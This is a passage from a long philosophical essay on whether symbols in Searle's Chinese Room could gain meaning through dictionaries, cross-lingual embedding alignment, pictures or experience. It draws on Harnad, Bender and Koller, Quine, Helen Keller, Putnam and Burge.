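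If we leave out 亮, the operator can still learn 好, 可食 and 水果, but needs 暗 to learn 亮 and 亮 to learn 暗, so can learn neither. These two words form a circle. The dictionary has three other circles: 好 with 坏, 不 with itself, and 东西 with itself. No word belongs to more than one circle, so a grounding set needs at least four words. The smallest grounding sets contain 不, 东西, either 好 or 坏, and either 亮 or 暗, so there are four of them.

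In any dictionary, a grounding set must include at least one word from every circle of definitions. Each word in a circle is defined using the previous one, so the reader must know the previous word first. A reader who starts without knowing any word in the circle therefore cannot learn any of them from the dictionary.

Breaking every circle is also enough. We start with any word the reader doesn't know. If its definition contains another unknown word, we move to that one, and so on. The path can't return to an earlier word, because that would be an unbroken circle. Since the dictionary is finite, the path must end at a word whose definition the reader fully understands. The reader learns that word, and we repeat the process until no unknown words are left.

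If the operator starts with no words, the reachable set is empty, because every definition contains at least one word. This result makes Harnad's merry-go-round precise, but it applies only to looking words up. The proof does not rule out an operator correctly guessing the meaning of 月 from a pattern in the dictionary, because guessing is not part of the rule.

### How much a real dictionary takes for granted

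Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, looked for the smallest grounding sets of four English dictionaries. Two of them, *Longman* and *Cambridge*, were intended for people with a limited vocabulary, and each supposedly defined every word using a list of 2,000 common words. But the definitions also used words that weren't on the lists, and some of those words had no definitions, so the researchers had to work out a sufficient list themselves.

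They first removed every word that no definition used, then every word that this left unused, and so on until they could remove no more. In the eight-word dictionary, this would remove 水果 and then 可食. They called what remained the Kernel and searched it for the smallest set of words that would break every circle. No known method solves this problem quickly for every network of words. For the two larger dictionaries, they accepted a set close to the smallest after several days of computing.

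| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | Grounding set | Share of all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 | 1.5% |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 | 1.5% |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 | 1.3% |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 | 1.5% |

So a reader who learned roughly one word in seventy by some other means could, in principle, learn all the others by looking them up. If Chinese dictionaries are similar, the operator would need only a few hundred well-chosen bilingual entries, rather than tens of thousands, along with a monolingual dictionary and a lot of time.

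In practice, the operator would need more than that. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues kept only the first meaning of each word and treated a definition as an unordered list of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They left out grammatical words such as "if" and "is" (or, in Chinese, 被), which a reader also has to know. Most definitions also describe only roughly what a word covers. The researchers thought that people almost certainly don't learn one small set of words from experience and all the rest from definitions.

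Over half of each grounding set, the missing one or two per cent, came from the Kernel's central part, where the words were on average no more concrete than those in the rest of the dictionary. So we can't assume that the missing words are names of things you can point to, like hamburgers, even though people tend to learn the Kernel's words younger than other words and use them more often.

Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025), in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, studied eight English dictionaries, partly to deal with words that have several meanings. They used software to turn each definition into a diagram of concepts and the relations between them. As they stripped these networks down, the remaining concepts were ones that people learn younger, but also more abstract. The ordinary word networks showed no such clear trend. The software also rejected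 many definitions, so the result is not conclusive, but it fits the eight-word example, where the operator needs to know 不 ("not"), which is hard to point to.

### The octopus and the Thai library

A learner with a large amount of ordinary Chinese writing could go beyond looking words up and study which words tend to occur together. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that no amount of writing would be enough to learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them, and understanding as working out the intention from the expression. A language model that learns only by predicting text is given just the expressions, which they call form, and has to guess the intentions.

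In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and type messages to each other over an undersea cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in B's place.

The small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that, and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail because it can't connect the words with sticks and bears.

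They also gave the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" That response is no longer much evidence for their view, because current models give sensible advice about bears. Those models can learn from the great deal that people have written about bears, whereas the octopus had only two people's conversations. It may therefore have failed because it had too little text, rather than because it had only text. Bender and Koller argue that more text wouldn't help, because people keep finding new things to talk about and the octopus could never memorise a reply to every message.

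Their case is clearer in an example about the programming language Java. Suppose a model learns from all the Java code on a public website but never sees what any program does when it runs, and we then ask it to run one. They think this is obviously unfair, because nothing in the training data connects the code with its effects. They concede that some of the code consists of tests that state what output a program should give for a certain input, and that a learner equipped to recognise these tests would have a partial connection. Ordinary writing has no exact equivalent, because sentences don't come with the objects they describe.

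The octopus is a strange choice for an argument about form alone, because it has experience of the world. It has presumably been hungry, met predators and noticed when it gets dark. If A mentions dinner every evening, the octopus might make a good guess about what "dinner" means. It is in between Harnad's two learners, with some experience but no human language. It would still have trouble with words for things it hasn't encountered, such as coconuts.

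In a 2023 essay, Bender replaced the octopus with the reader. In her version, you are alone in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and food, and you don't know any Thai. Someone has removed every book with pictures or with writing in another language. She asks whether you could learn to read Thai. Most of the essay appears in Observational Epidemiology's blog post *Trip to the library* (2025).

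Bender describes what people usually suggest, and her replies:

- **Find an illustrated encyclopedia, or English words in a scientific article.** These have gone.
- **List the most common strings of letters and assume they are words like "the" and "to".** Thai doesn't put spaces between words, and such words would tell you little about the content anyway.
- **See which words are unusually common in each section of the library.** This sorts the words by topic, but you still don't know what the topics are.
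- **Find a translation of a book you know well.** This brings in information from outside the library.

Bender concludes that you could become very good at recognising what Thai looks like, and might even write something a Thai speaker could make sense of, but you wouldn't know Thai. In her lecture slides, *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting* (Bender, 2023), she says more carefully that the only strategies that work are those that bring in external information. She still holds this view in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (Bender, 2026), which has a section headed "The meaning is not in the text".

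The careful version is easier to defend than the claim that you couldn't learn Thai. A visitor who found a book with Thai page numbers could learn the ten Thai digits in a few minutes by turning the pages. This relies on knowing that people number pages in order, but a visitor can't avoid bringing that knowledge. The visitor could then use the digits to find dates, and perhaps use the dates to find the names of the months. The visitor is Harnad's second-language learner, for whom the task is difficult but perhaps not hopeless. Bender wants to draw a conclusion about language models, which she thinks have no such knowledge. Her argument therefore depends on ruling out whatever makes the visitor's task easier, which leaves a visitor who is not much like us.

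### Matching two languages by their shape

Finding a translation of a known book would help the visitor a great deal, but the books don't have to be translations of each other.

Suppose the operator has the eight-word Chinese dictionary and the same dictionary in English, with its entries shuffled, but nothing that shows which Chinese word matches which English one. Two of the Chinese words, 不 and 东西, define themselves, as do "not" and "thing" in English. 不 appears in four other definitions and 东西 in only one, so 不 is "not" and 东西 is "thing". The word whose definition contains 东西 must be "fruit", and the other word in that definition must be "eatable". The word that defines "eatable" must be "good", and its opposite is "bad".

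This leaves 亮 and 暗, which the operator can't tell apart because swapping them throughout the dictionary would leave it with the same entries. The other seven words in the original fifteen-word dictionary solve this problem, because red is a dark colour, yellow is a light one, and the dictionary has two red fruits but only one yellow fruit. The operator can now tell dark from light, but not an apple from a tomato, because the dictionary defines both as "red fruit".

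Real languages don't match this neatly, so computer scientists use a version that tolerates some error. A program reads a large amount of text in one language and gives each word a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar numbers, so we can think of the words as points in a space, with "hamburger" near "sandwich" and far from "Tuesday". A second program does the same with separate text in another language. If speakers of the two languages talk about roughly the same things, the two clouds of points should have roughly the same shape, and we should be able to rotate one until it fits the other.

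Conneau and colleagues, in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), were the first to do this successfully without using any translated words or sentences. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018) describes their method step by step. The method begins by training two parts of a program against each other. One part rotates the first language's cloud of points, and the other classifies points as belonging to the rotated cloud or to the second language's cloud. The first part adjusts the rotation until the second can't reliably distinguish the two.

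The result is a rough fit, which the program uses to make a small dictionary of common words. It keeps a pair only if each word is the other's best match. It then looks for the turn that brings these pairs closest together. If the columns of $X$ are the points for the words in one language, and the matching columns of $Y$ are the points for their partners, it has to find

$$W^* = \arg\min_{W} \|WX - Y\|,$$

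where $W$ can rotate or reflect the space but can't stretch it. As *Edeflip* (2025), a paper on translating between English and Yoruba, explains, this has an exact solution. A standard procedure, the singular value decomposition, breaks $YX^T$ into a product $U\Sigma V^T$, and the best turn is $W^* = UV^T$. The better fit gives a better dictionary, which gives a better fit, and the program can repeat the process several times. Finally, it corrects for a few points that are close to almost everything, which would otherwise turn up as the translation of far too many words.

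For Spanish and English, the method translated single words with up to 83.3% accuracy, about as well as methods that start with a bilingual dictionary. But Spanish and English are an easy pair. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* found that the method did much worse with some languages that have many word endings. It also did much worse when the two bodies of text covered different subjects or when the researchers had made the two sets of embeddings in different ways.

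Chinese and Thai are harder. Li, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, report that existing methods of this kind got every word wrong for many pairs of distant languages, such as English and Japanese. Their own method scored between 13.64% and 55.53% when they paired English with Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and Thai. Even a dictionary that is wrong half the time is far better than guessing among thousands of words. An operator who had some idea of what the stories were likely to be about could correct many of the mistakes.

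The method also needs a great deal of text. *When your Cousin has the Right Connections* (2023) reports that the best techniques fail for languages with very little written material, because the embeddings are too poor. For several Indian languages, it instead used a closely related language with more text and looked for words with similar spellings, which would not help with Chinese and English. *Edeflip* used a dictionary made by people because the opening contest would have taken too much computing.

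Recent work has made matching by shape more reliable and applied it to more than words. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a way to convert one language model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text in both. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, replace the contest with a direct measure of how well the two shapes fit. On tasks that include matching words across languages, their method performs as well as methods that use known pairs, but needs few or none.

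### What the operator could work out

Searle wrote in 1990 that he had no way to learn the meanings of the symbols in the room. This is probably too strong a claim about a person with enough Chinese text and time. His set-up even supplies text in a second language, because the people outside hand in stories and questions in both English and Chinese. With an enormous number of these and skill at arithmetic, the operator could match the two languages without other help. Like evening lessons, learning Chinese this way would leave his argument against strong AI intact.

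Bender and Koller wrote that if programs that learned from unpaired text ever translated as well as those that learned from translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion that meaning can't come from form alone. But they also suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. For single words, at least, that seems right. The operator who reads only Hungarian could match the two eight-word dictionaries as well as an English speaker could by counting where each word appears, without understanding any of the words.

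The matching produces a bilingual dictionary, so the structure of the text can supply the missing link for the English-speaking operator. But someone learning Chinese as a first language has no other cloud of points to compare with the Chinese one.

The second cloud can also come from pictures. In another of their examples, Bender and Koller imagined a system that learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to show which words go with which pictures. They thought it would be ridiculous to ask such a system how many dogs in a photograph were jumping. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) shows that shape alone can produce a rough match between embeddings of different kinds of data, such as images and text, without any paired examples. A rough match is far from enough to count jumping dogs, but it means that words can be connected with pictures without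 captions. The pictures still have to come from outside the text, so Harnad's first-language learner, who has only the dictionary, is no better off. That learner could succeed only if the relations among Chinese words were enough to determine what the words stand for, which the matching experiments don't test.

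## What do pictures add that a dictionary does not?

Suppose someone pastes a picture over every English word in the operator's dictionary. The word 汉堡包 is now beside a photograph of a hamburger, and 吃 ("eat") is beside a drawing of a person with a fork in their mouth. The operator no longer needs English to use the dictionary, so the woman who reads only Hungarian, who got almost nothing from the English column, can use the pictures as well as an English speaker can.

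The pictures rely on the operator's knowledge of what things look like and what people do with them, just as the English column relied on her knowledge of English. If she had never come across a hamburger, she would learn from the photograph that 汉堡包 stands for something round, brown and layered, but not that people eat it or complain when it is burnt.

### Six entries in pictures

Pictures don't clearly convey all six words that helped the operator with Searle's restaurant story. "Hamburger" and "eat" are easy to show. A photograph of a restaurant might also mean "table" or "dinner". A blackened hamburger could mean "burnt", "black" or "ruined", but a second picture of a burnt house would rule out anything to do with food. "Order" is harder, because a picture of a man talking to a waiter could equally illustrate "talk", "ask" or "waiter".

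"Not" is the hardest of the six to draw. The obvious picture is a hamburger with a red cross through it, but the cross is itself a symbol whose meaning the operator has to know. It might mean that there are no hamburgers, that nobody may eat them, or that "hamburger" is the wrong answer. The same drawing would fit 没吃, 不吃 and a third phrase, 别吃, which tells someone not to eat, equally well.

"Because" is also hard to draw. An artist could draw a burnt hamburger and then a man walking out, but the drawings would fit "then", "because" and "although" equally well. For "justice", the artist might draw a blindfolded woman holding scales, but only an operator who already knows that she represents justice will see more than a woman weighing something.

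A monolingual dictionary could supply some of the missing words once the operator had learned others from pictures. In the eight-word dictionary, the operator could learn all the other words from 坏 ("bad"), 亮 ("light"), 不 ("not") and 东西 ("thing"). A picture of a lamp might convey 亮, but no picture conveys 不 well. Every picture shows a thing, so no single picture is much help with 东西. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found that the words at the centre of real dictionaries are no more concrete than the rest, so the problem isn't limited to this small example.

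Pictures can teach some grammar if they come with whole sentences. Suppose a drawing of a manager scolding a customer has two captions, 经理骂了顾客 and 顾客被经理骂了. A second drawing shows the customer scolding the manager and has the caption 顾客骂了经理. An operator who knows the words for the two people can see that the person scolding usually comes first, and that 被 reverses the order. Knowing this would have prevented the operator's earlier mistake about who scolded whom. But the operator needs several drawings to learn one character, and has to notice what changes between them.

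### A rabbit runs past

Even a good picture of a visible thing fits more than one meaning. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist studying a language that nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "gavagai" might mean "animal", "white" or "it's running away".

The linguist can rule those out by waiting to see brown rabbits, sleeping rabbits and other animals. Quine's harder alternatives are meanings that fit whenever "rabbit" does. The word could stand for rabbit parts still attached to a rabbit, or for a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its attached parts and its current stage.

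A little arithmetic shows why these are different problems. Suppose a word has $C$ wrong meanings that the learner takes seriously, and each has a probability $p$ of fitting any one scene in which someone uses the word. If the scenes are independent, the expected number of wrong meanings that still fit after $n$ scenes is

$$C \times p^n.$$

If there are a thousand wrong meanings and each fits a given scene with probability $p = 0.3$, the expected number that fit every scene falls to about 0.7 after six scenes. But "attached rabbit parts" fits every scene with a rabbit in it, so its $p$ is 1 and no number of such scenes will rule it out.

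The linguist could try asking whether this gavagai is the same one as that, since a rabbit's ear and its foot are different parts of the same rabbit. But that requires a translation of "same", and Quine argued that the linguist could always adjust that translation to fit either theory. He concluded that there is no fact about which theory is right, a much stronger claim than that the linguist would find it hard to tell.

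Children don't seem to consider that a new word might mean "attached rabbit parts". The psychologist Ellen Markman proposed that they start by assuming that a new word probably names a whole object, that it covers other things of the same kind, and that it doesn't name something they already have a word for. A child who knows "cup" and sees a cup next to a whisk will therefore take a new word to mean the whisk. Children also use where the speaker is looking to work out what a word means. A picture dictionary has no speaker, but a photograph of one rabbit on a blank background draws attention to the rabbit much as a speaker's gaze would.

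These assumptions explain which meaning people guess, but not what would make the guess correct, so they don't refute Quine. They may still be enough for the operator's purposes. If Chinese speakers made the same assumptions when they learned the words as children, the operator's guesses will usually agree with theirs.

### Learning words across scenes

Chen Yu and Linda Smith tested how well people can narrow down meanings in *Rapid Word Learning Under Uncertainty via Cross-Situational Statistics* (2007). Adults saw several unfamiliar objects on a screen and heard the same number of made-up words, with no sign of which word went with which object. Each of the eighteen words came up six times. Afterwards the participants heard each word and chose its object from four.

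When the words and objects came two at a time, people learned an average of more than 16 of the 18 words. With three at a time they learned more than 13, and with four nearly 10. They would have got four or five right by guessing. The training took less than six minutes. Smith and Yu later found that babies of twelve and fourteen months could do a simpler version with six words. They inferred this from how long the babies looked at the right object.

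The participants may not have been counting how often each word appeared with each object. John Trueswell and colleagues argued in *Propose but Verify* (2013) that learners make one guess about a word and keep it until it fails. In their experiments, people who had guessed wrong did no better than chance the next time they heard the word, even though the right object had been on the screen before. The operator has scratch paper and could keep a tally instead.

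Matching words to objects on a plain screen is easier than matching them to what the operator would see through a window. In *Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning* (1999), Jane Gillette, Henry Gleitman and colleagues showed adults silent videos of mothers playing with their young children. A beep marked each moment when the mother had said a particular word, and the viewers had to guess the word. After six clips, they guessed 45% of the nouns correctly but only 15% of the verbs. Verbs like "think" were especially hard because people look much the same whether or not they are thinking.

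These viewers already knew English, so they only had to find a familiar word. The operator also knows English and would probably have the same trouble. But when viewers could also read the mothers' sentences, with a nonsense word in place of the verb, they identified about 90% of the verbs. So pictures with text help more than pictures alone, at least for someone who can read most of the text.

### Acting among Chinese speakers

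According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Tim Crane argues in *The Mechanical Mind* that if Searle's operator memorised the rules and then acted among Chinese people, the operator would "before too long come to realize what these symbols mean".

This causes a problem for Searle's answer to the systems reply, in which the operator memorises everything and works outdoors. There, the operator can see what people do. The rules may produce the sentence 我要一个汉堡包 ("I want a hamburger") in a restaurant, and a few minutes later a waiter brings a hamburger. After this happens several times, the operator would find it hard not to learn what 汉堡包 means. Searle can insist that the operator still doesn't know only if the operator ignores everything except the shapes and sounds.

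Acting also lets the operator experiment. A customer can ask for a 汉堡包 at breakfast and see what arrives, while someone looking at photographs has to wait for one that separates "hamburger" from "lunch". Other people will also correct mistakes. If the operator points at 焦 on the menu to order a burnt hamburger and receives something with caramel (焦糖) on it, the waiter may explain, or at least look puzzled.

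Crane doesn't treat any of this as a defence of strong AI. He accepts that neither the operator in the room nor the room alone understands Chinese, and says that meaning might begin if the outside world could affect the room. He adds that this concedes Searle's main point, that thinking can't be only the manipulation of symbols. Crane's operator also learns with a human mind, much as a tourist does, so the example doesn't show how a computer would do among Chinese speakers.

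### Helen Keller at the pump

Rapaport thinks that Helen Keller really did escape from a Chinese Room. An illness at nineteen months left Keller, who became a well-known American author, blind and deaf. In March 1887, when Keller was six, Anne Sullivan came to teach her and began by spelling words into her hand with finger signs. Keller learned to spell "doll" on the first morning, but she later wrote that she hadn't known that words existed and was "simply making my fingers go in monkey-like imitation".

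By 1 April Keller could spell 25 nouns and four verbs, and she spelled many of them when Sullivan handed her the right object. But she kept confusing "mug" and "milk". When she spelled "milk" she pointed to the mug, and when she spelled "mug" she mimed drinking. (In Keller's autobiography, the liquid is water.) Rapaport suggests that she had always encountered the mug and its contents together, as parts of one event. This is a small, real example of Quine's problem, because both meanings fitted every lesson and repeating the lesson couldn't show her which was right.

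On 5 April Sullivan took Keller to the pump. As cold water ran over one of Keller's hands, Sullivan spelled "w-a-t-e-r" into the other. Keller wrote that she then knew the word meant "the wonderful cool something that was flowing over my hand". She immediately asked for the names of the pump, the trellis and Sullivan. Within a few hours she had learned about thirty new words.

The experience at the pump ended Keller's confusion between a container and its contents, but that doesn't explain why she learned the next thirty words so quickly. Rapaport argues that she had learned what a name is. She could already use the connections she had made between some finger movements and some objects. Now she could also think about those connections and understand that a movement was the *name* of a thing, so she could ask what any other thing was called. Rapaport describes the change using SNePS, a program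 that stores knowledge as a network. At first, the network links things to their names but can't represent any fact about those links. Once it acquires a concept of a name, it can record that water's name is "water".

Keller went on to learn words that are hard to picture. She learned "on" and "in" by standing on a chair and in her wardrobe. She also pinned paper labels to things and made sentences by arranging objects and words together, such as her doll on the bed with the right words beside it. "Love" and "think" took longer because Sullivan had no object for Keller to touch.

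Keller's case shows how a few words tied to experience can help someone learn a whole language. Rapaport also wants to show that a computer could do the same by manipulating symbols. The water and the spelling both reached Keller as nerve signals, so in his view she was linking one set of internal symbols to another, as he had wanted to do with the Japanese diagrams. He thinks pictures, too, would only add more internal symbols.

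In *Helen Keller Was Never in a Chinese Room* (2010), the philosopher Jason Ford objected that Rapaport and Searle use "syntax" and "semantics" in different senses and are arguing at cross purposes. Rapaport replied that Ford had misunderstood the theory. He defended it again in *Computers Are Syntax All the Way Down* (2018), this time against another critic, Cem Bozşahin.

Ford's complaint seems fair about at least one step in Rapaport's argument. Rapaport counts any relation between two things in the same system as syntax, including the relation between the feel of water and the feel of a spelled word. Searle uses the term more narrowly, to mean handling symbols by their shape. Keller is a counterexample to Searle if the feeling of cold water is a symbol in his sense, but he would say it isn't a symbol.

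Keller also wasn't much like a computer with no first language. Before Sullivan came, she could fold and sort clean laundry, and she had made up her own signs. To suggest hunting for eggs, for example, she put her doubled hands on the ground to mean something round in the grass. She was already familiar with eggs, grass and water when she learned the words for them. In this she resembled the operator with the picture dictionary, who already knows what hamburgers are.

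### A Chinese room that understands

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and Stuart Eisenstadt argued that programs had already connected words to things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their chapter *A Chinese Room that Understands* (2002) separates two claims. The first is that any program that passes as a Chinese speaker must understand Chinese, which they think Searle refuted. The second is that a computer can be programmed to meet our ordinary criteria for understanding, and they think Searle's argument does not affect this claim.

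They insist that the question can't be settled without a definition of "understand" that provides a test. They don't think behaviour alone is enough, and compare the room to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums but was picking up unconscious cues from his trainer. For their definition, they borrow a distinction from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. The *extension* of "hamburger" is all the hamburgers there are. Its *intension* is whatever determines which things belong in that group, such as a procedure for telling hamburgers from everything else. On their view, a system understands a word if it uses a suitable intension, and we can check whether a program does this by looking inside it.

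Simon and Eisenstadt then argue that three existing programs do understand. The programs learn intensions by associating words and phrases with the things they stand for, "as detected through sensory stimuli". Simon and Eisenstadt consider the evidence for their second claim overwhelming. They think it is easier to show that a machine understands than that a person does, because we can inspect a machine's procedures more closely than a person's.

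Rapaport, who sides with them against Searle, was less impressed. In his review of the book containing the chapter, he pointed out that each of the three programs implements only part of a theory of how to understand language, though he still called this progress.

A follower of Searle would ask what input the programs received. Zbie, an earlier program by Simon's student Laurent Siklóssy, learned languages in the manner of textbooks that use captioned drawings, but it received formal descriptions instead of the drawings. For a picture of a hat on a table, it received something like on(hat, table), together with a sentence in the language it was learning. By comparing many such pairs, it could work out which words went with which parts of the descriptions.

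This is in effect a bilingual dictionary. Somebody had looked at the drawing, recognised a hat and written it down in a second set of symbols, and the program then matched one set with the other. Many later simulations of how children learn words did the same. *Is this a wampimuk?*, a paper on linking words to real photographs, notes that these simulations traditionally represented the world as a set of labels for the objects and actions in a scene. Such a program can show how to choose among meanings it has already been given, but not how to find the object in the first place, such as a rabbit in the grass.

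Real images would answer this complaint, but a follower of Searle would still object that an operator carrying out such a program by hand could match Chinese characters with the camera's output without ever learning that either had to do with hats. Simon and Eisenstadt can reply that the operator's ignorance doesn't matter if the program's procedure does pick out hats. This is a better position than relying on good answers alone, because the original rule book could not find hats. Searle's follower would say that the program is still only sorting, and that Simon and Eisenstadt have defined "understand" so that sorting is enough.

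### What the operator brings to the picture

The programmers could copy the picture dictionary into the rule book, as they earlier did with the English words. A computer stores a photograph as a grid of small squares, with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue in each. A photograph a thousand squares wide and a thousand high is therefore three million numbers. An operator who read one number a second without stopping would need nearly five weeks to read the entry for 汉堡包, and would still not have seen a hamburger.

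An operator who guessed what the numbers stood for could colour in the squares on a large sheet of graph paper and see a picture of a hamburger. But the programmers could shuffle the squares and change the rules to match, just as they could put the English words into code, and the operator would then see only a jumble of coloured squares. The picture therefore helps the operator only when it is in a form that a person can recognise by sight.

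Harnad argued in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* that an image inside a system no more means the object it depicts than the image in a camera does. Resembling a horse isn't enough to make an image about horses. People can interpret the camera's image as a horse, but then its meaning is derived from their interpretation. Harnad would not call the image a symbol, because its shape depends on the shape of the horse, whereas the word "horse" looks nothing like one. Rapaport, by contrast, counts everything inside the head as symbols.

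Harnad explains what is missing by distinguishing between telling things apart and identifying them. A system can tell two things apart by laying an image of one over an image of the other and measuring how much they differ, without knowing what either image shows. Stored images aren't enough to identify something as a horse, because there are endlessly many views of horses and they shade gradually into views of mules and donkeys. The system has to find the features that horses share and that things easily mistaken for horses lack, and for most categories it has to learn them from experience. Even then, Harnad says, it has only a set of category names, which don't work as symbols until the system can combine them into statements that could be true or false.

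A live camera would not change this by itself, since its feed would reach the operator as more numbers. Programs can now learn the relevant features from large collections of photographs, so a person no longer has to supply the ability to identify a hamburger. The operator learned to identify hamburgers in childhood, along with how they taste and what they are for, and one photograph is enough to connect all of that to 汉堡包.

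## Is a link between word and thing enough for understanding, and is it needed?

A photograph can link 汉堡包 to hamburgers, and so can a line in a bilingual dictionary if the reader knows English. But a word can be linked to a thing without the person using the word understanding it. The characters in Searle's room already had referents because of the Chinese speakers outside, and the operator still didn't understand them.

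Someone can also know what a word stands for and still miss part of its meaning. In 1892 the German logician Gottlob Frege pointed out that two expressions can have the same referent but mean different things to a person who understands both. In Chinese, for example, 启明 and 长庚 are old names for a bright star that appears before dawn and one that appears after sunset, respectively. Both are really the planet Venus. If the operator's dictionary says only "Venus" for each, the operator will know what the words stand for, but will be baffled by a story in which an astronomer discovers that 启明 is 长庚.

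How much a link contributes to understanding may depend on the kind of link, and philosophers disagree about what connects a word to its referent.

### What makes a word stand for something

Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures he gave in 1970, that what a name refers to depends on the name's history. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it passes from speaker to speaker. Someone far along this chain can use the name to refer to that person even if most of what they believe about the person is false. But each new speaker has to intend to use the name for whoever the previous speaker meant. If you hear about Napoleon and then name your pet aardvark "Napoleon", you have started a new chain.

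Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about words for kinds of things in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water, and the locals call it "water", but it is a different chemical, which he calls XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. A man called Oscar and his double on Twin Earth have the same thoughts and feelings in their heads, but Oscar's word refers to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. Oscar means whatever is the same liquid as the stuff around him, and scientists may take a long time to find out what that is. Putnam concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

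According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam later applied this to a brain in a vat, whose nerves are connected to a computer that simulates a world. The brain might produce something that sounded like English, but its word "vat" would have no connection with real vats, so the brain could not wonder whether it was in one.

Other speakers can also supply the link between a word and a thing. Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were the same. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because other people could tell the trees apart and he used the word as they did. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Similarly, a person can wear a gold ring and talk about it while relying on a jeweller to find out whether it is gold.

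The philosopher Tyler Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, applied the point to thoughts as well as words. A man who has had arthritis for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints. "Any dictionary could have told him the same," Burge adds. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same aches and medical history, in a community whose doctors also use "arthritis" for some ailments of the thigh. There, the man's remark would express a different belief, and possibly a true one. Putnam's slogan is therefore a little misleading, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind* explains, because Burge thinks meanings are in the head but the outside world helps determine which meanings they are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* reports that few philosophers in the early twenty-first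 century denied Burge's view.

A different tradition holds that meaning comes from the relations between a person's thoughts. On this account, "hamburger" gets its meaning partly because thinking of a hamburger leads to thoughts about beef, buns and lunch. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend such a theory for people and argue that language models probably capture important parts of meaning in the same way.

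According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle resisted the view that meaning depends on the outside world and continued to think of it as subjective. In *Intentionality* (1983), he replied that Putnam's concepts of elms and beeches can't be quite the same, because Putnam knows that they are different species. That knowledge seems too little to explain why "elm" refers to elms rather than beeches, since it applies equally to both. Searle could add that Putnam thinks of an elm as whatever experts call an "elm". That thought is in Putnam's head, but it picks out the right tree only with the experts' help.

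### The operator looks up "elm"

On Kripke's account, the operator without a dictionary doesn't refer to hamburgers when copying out 汉堡包, because the operator isn't trying to use the characters as Chinese speakers do and may not even realise that they are words. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* similarly argues that, for language models, relying on other speakers can't replace having the right intentions.

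The operator might join the chain just by suspecting that the shapes are words, circling 汉堡包, and wondering what these people keep writing about. The operator would then be wondering about hamburgers without knowing it, but nobody would say that the operator understood the word.

Putnam would not say that such an operator had acquired the word. He imagines someone who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger, and remarks that there isn't much point in talking about tigers with him. To count as having acquired a word, a speaker has to know something about what people take a typical example to be like. For tigers, this includes having stripes. How much a speaker has to know varies from word to word. English speakers have to be able to tell tigers from leopards, but not elms from beeches. Putnam also imagines a tribe in which anyone who couldn't recognise an elm would not count as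 knowing the word for it, so "elm" would be only a rough translation of the tribe's word.

An operator who finds "hamburger" next to 汉堡包 easily meets the standard for that word. If the operator knows as little about trees as Putnam did, finding "elm" next to 榆树 won't teach them what distinguishes an elm. But the English word already connects them with English-speaking botanists who can identify elms, so they can now refer to elms in Chinese. This is an unusual case where the English word is better than a picture, because a photograph of an elm would probably have led the same operator to write down "tree".

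The theory that a word's meaning is its role leaves open whose use of the word matters. 汉堡包 has an elaborate role in the rule book, but it has almost none in the operator's own thinking until the dictionary gives it the role that "hamburger" already had. A supporter of the systems reply can say that the word's role in the rule book was already enough for understanding, at least by the system.

Searle would not accept that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as writing in 1989 that formal symbols have no meaning "except insofar as someone outside the system gives it to them". An operator who reads the dictionary can give the characters meaning in the same way as the Chinese speakers who read the answers. The characters' meaning is still derived, but it now derives partly from the operator, who is inside the room.

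### A label on a crate

Suppose a restaurant receives a crate of frozen hamburgers labeled 汉堡包. Someone looked into the crate before choosing the label, so the label is connected to its referent about as closely as it could be, but it doesn't understand anything.

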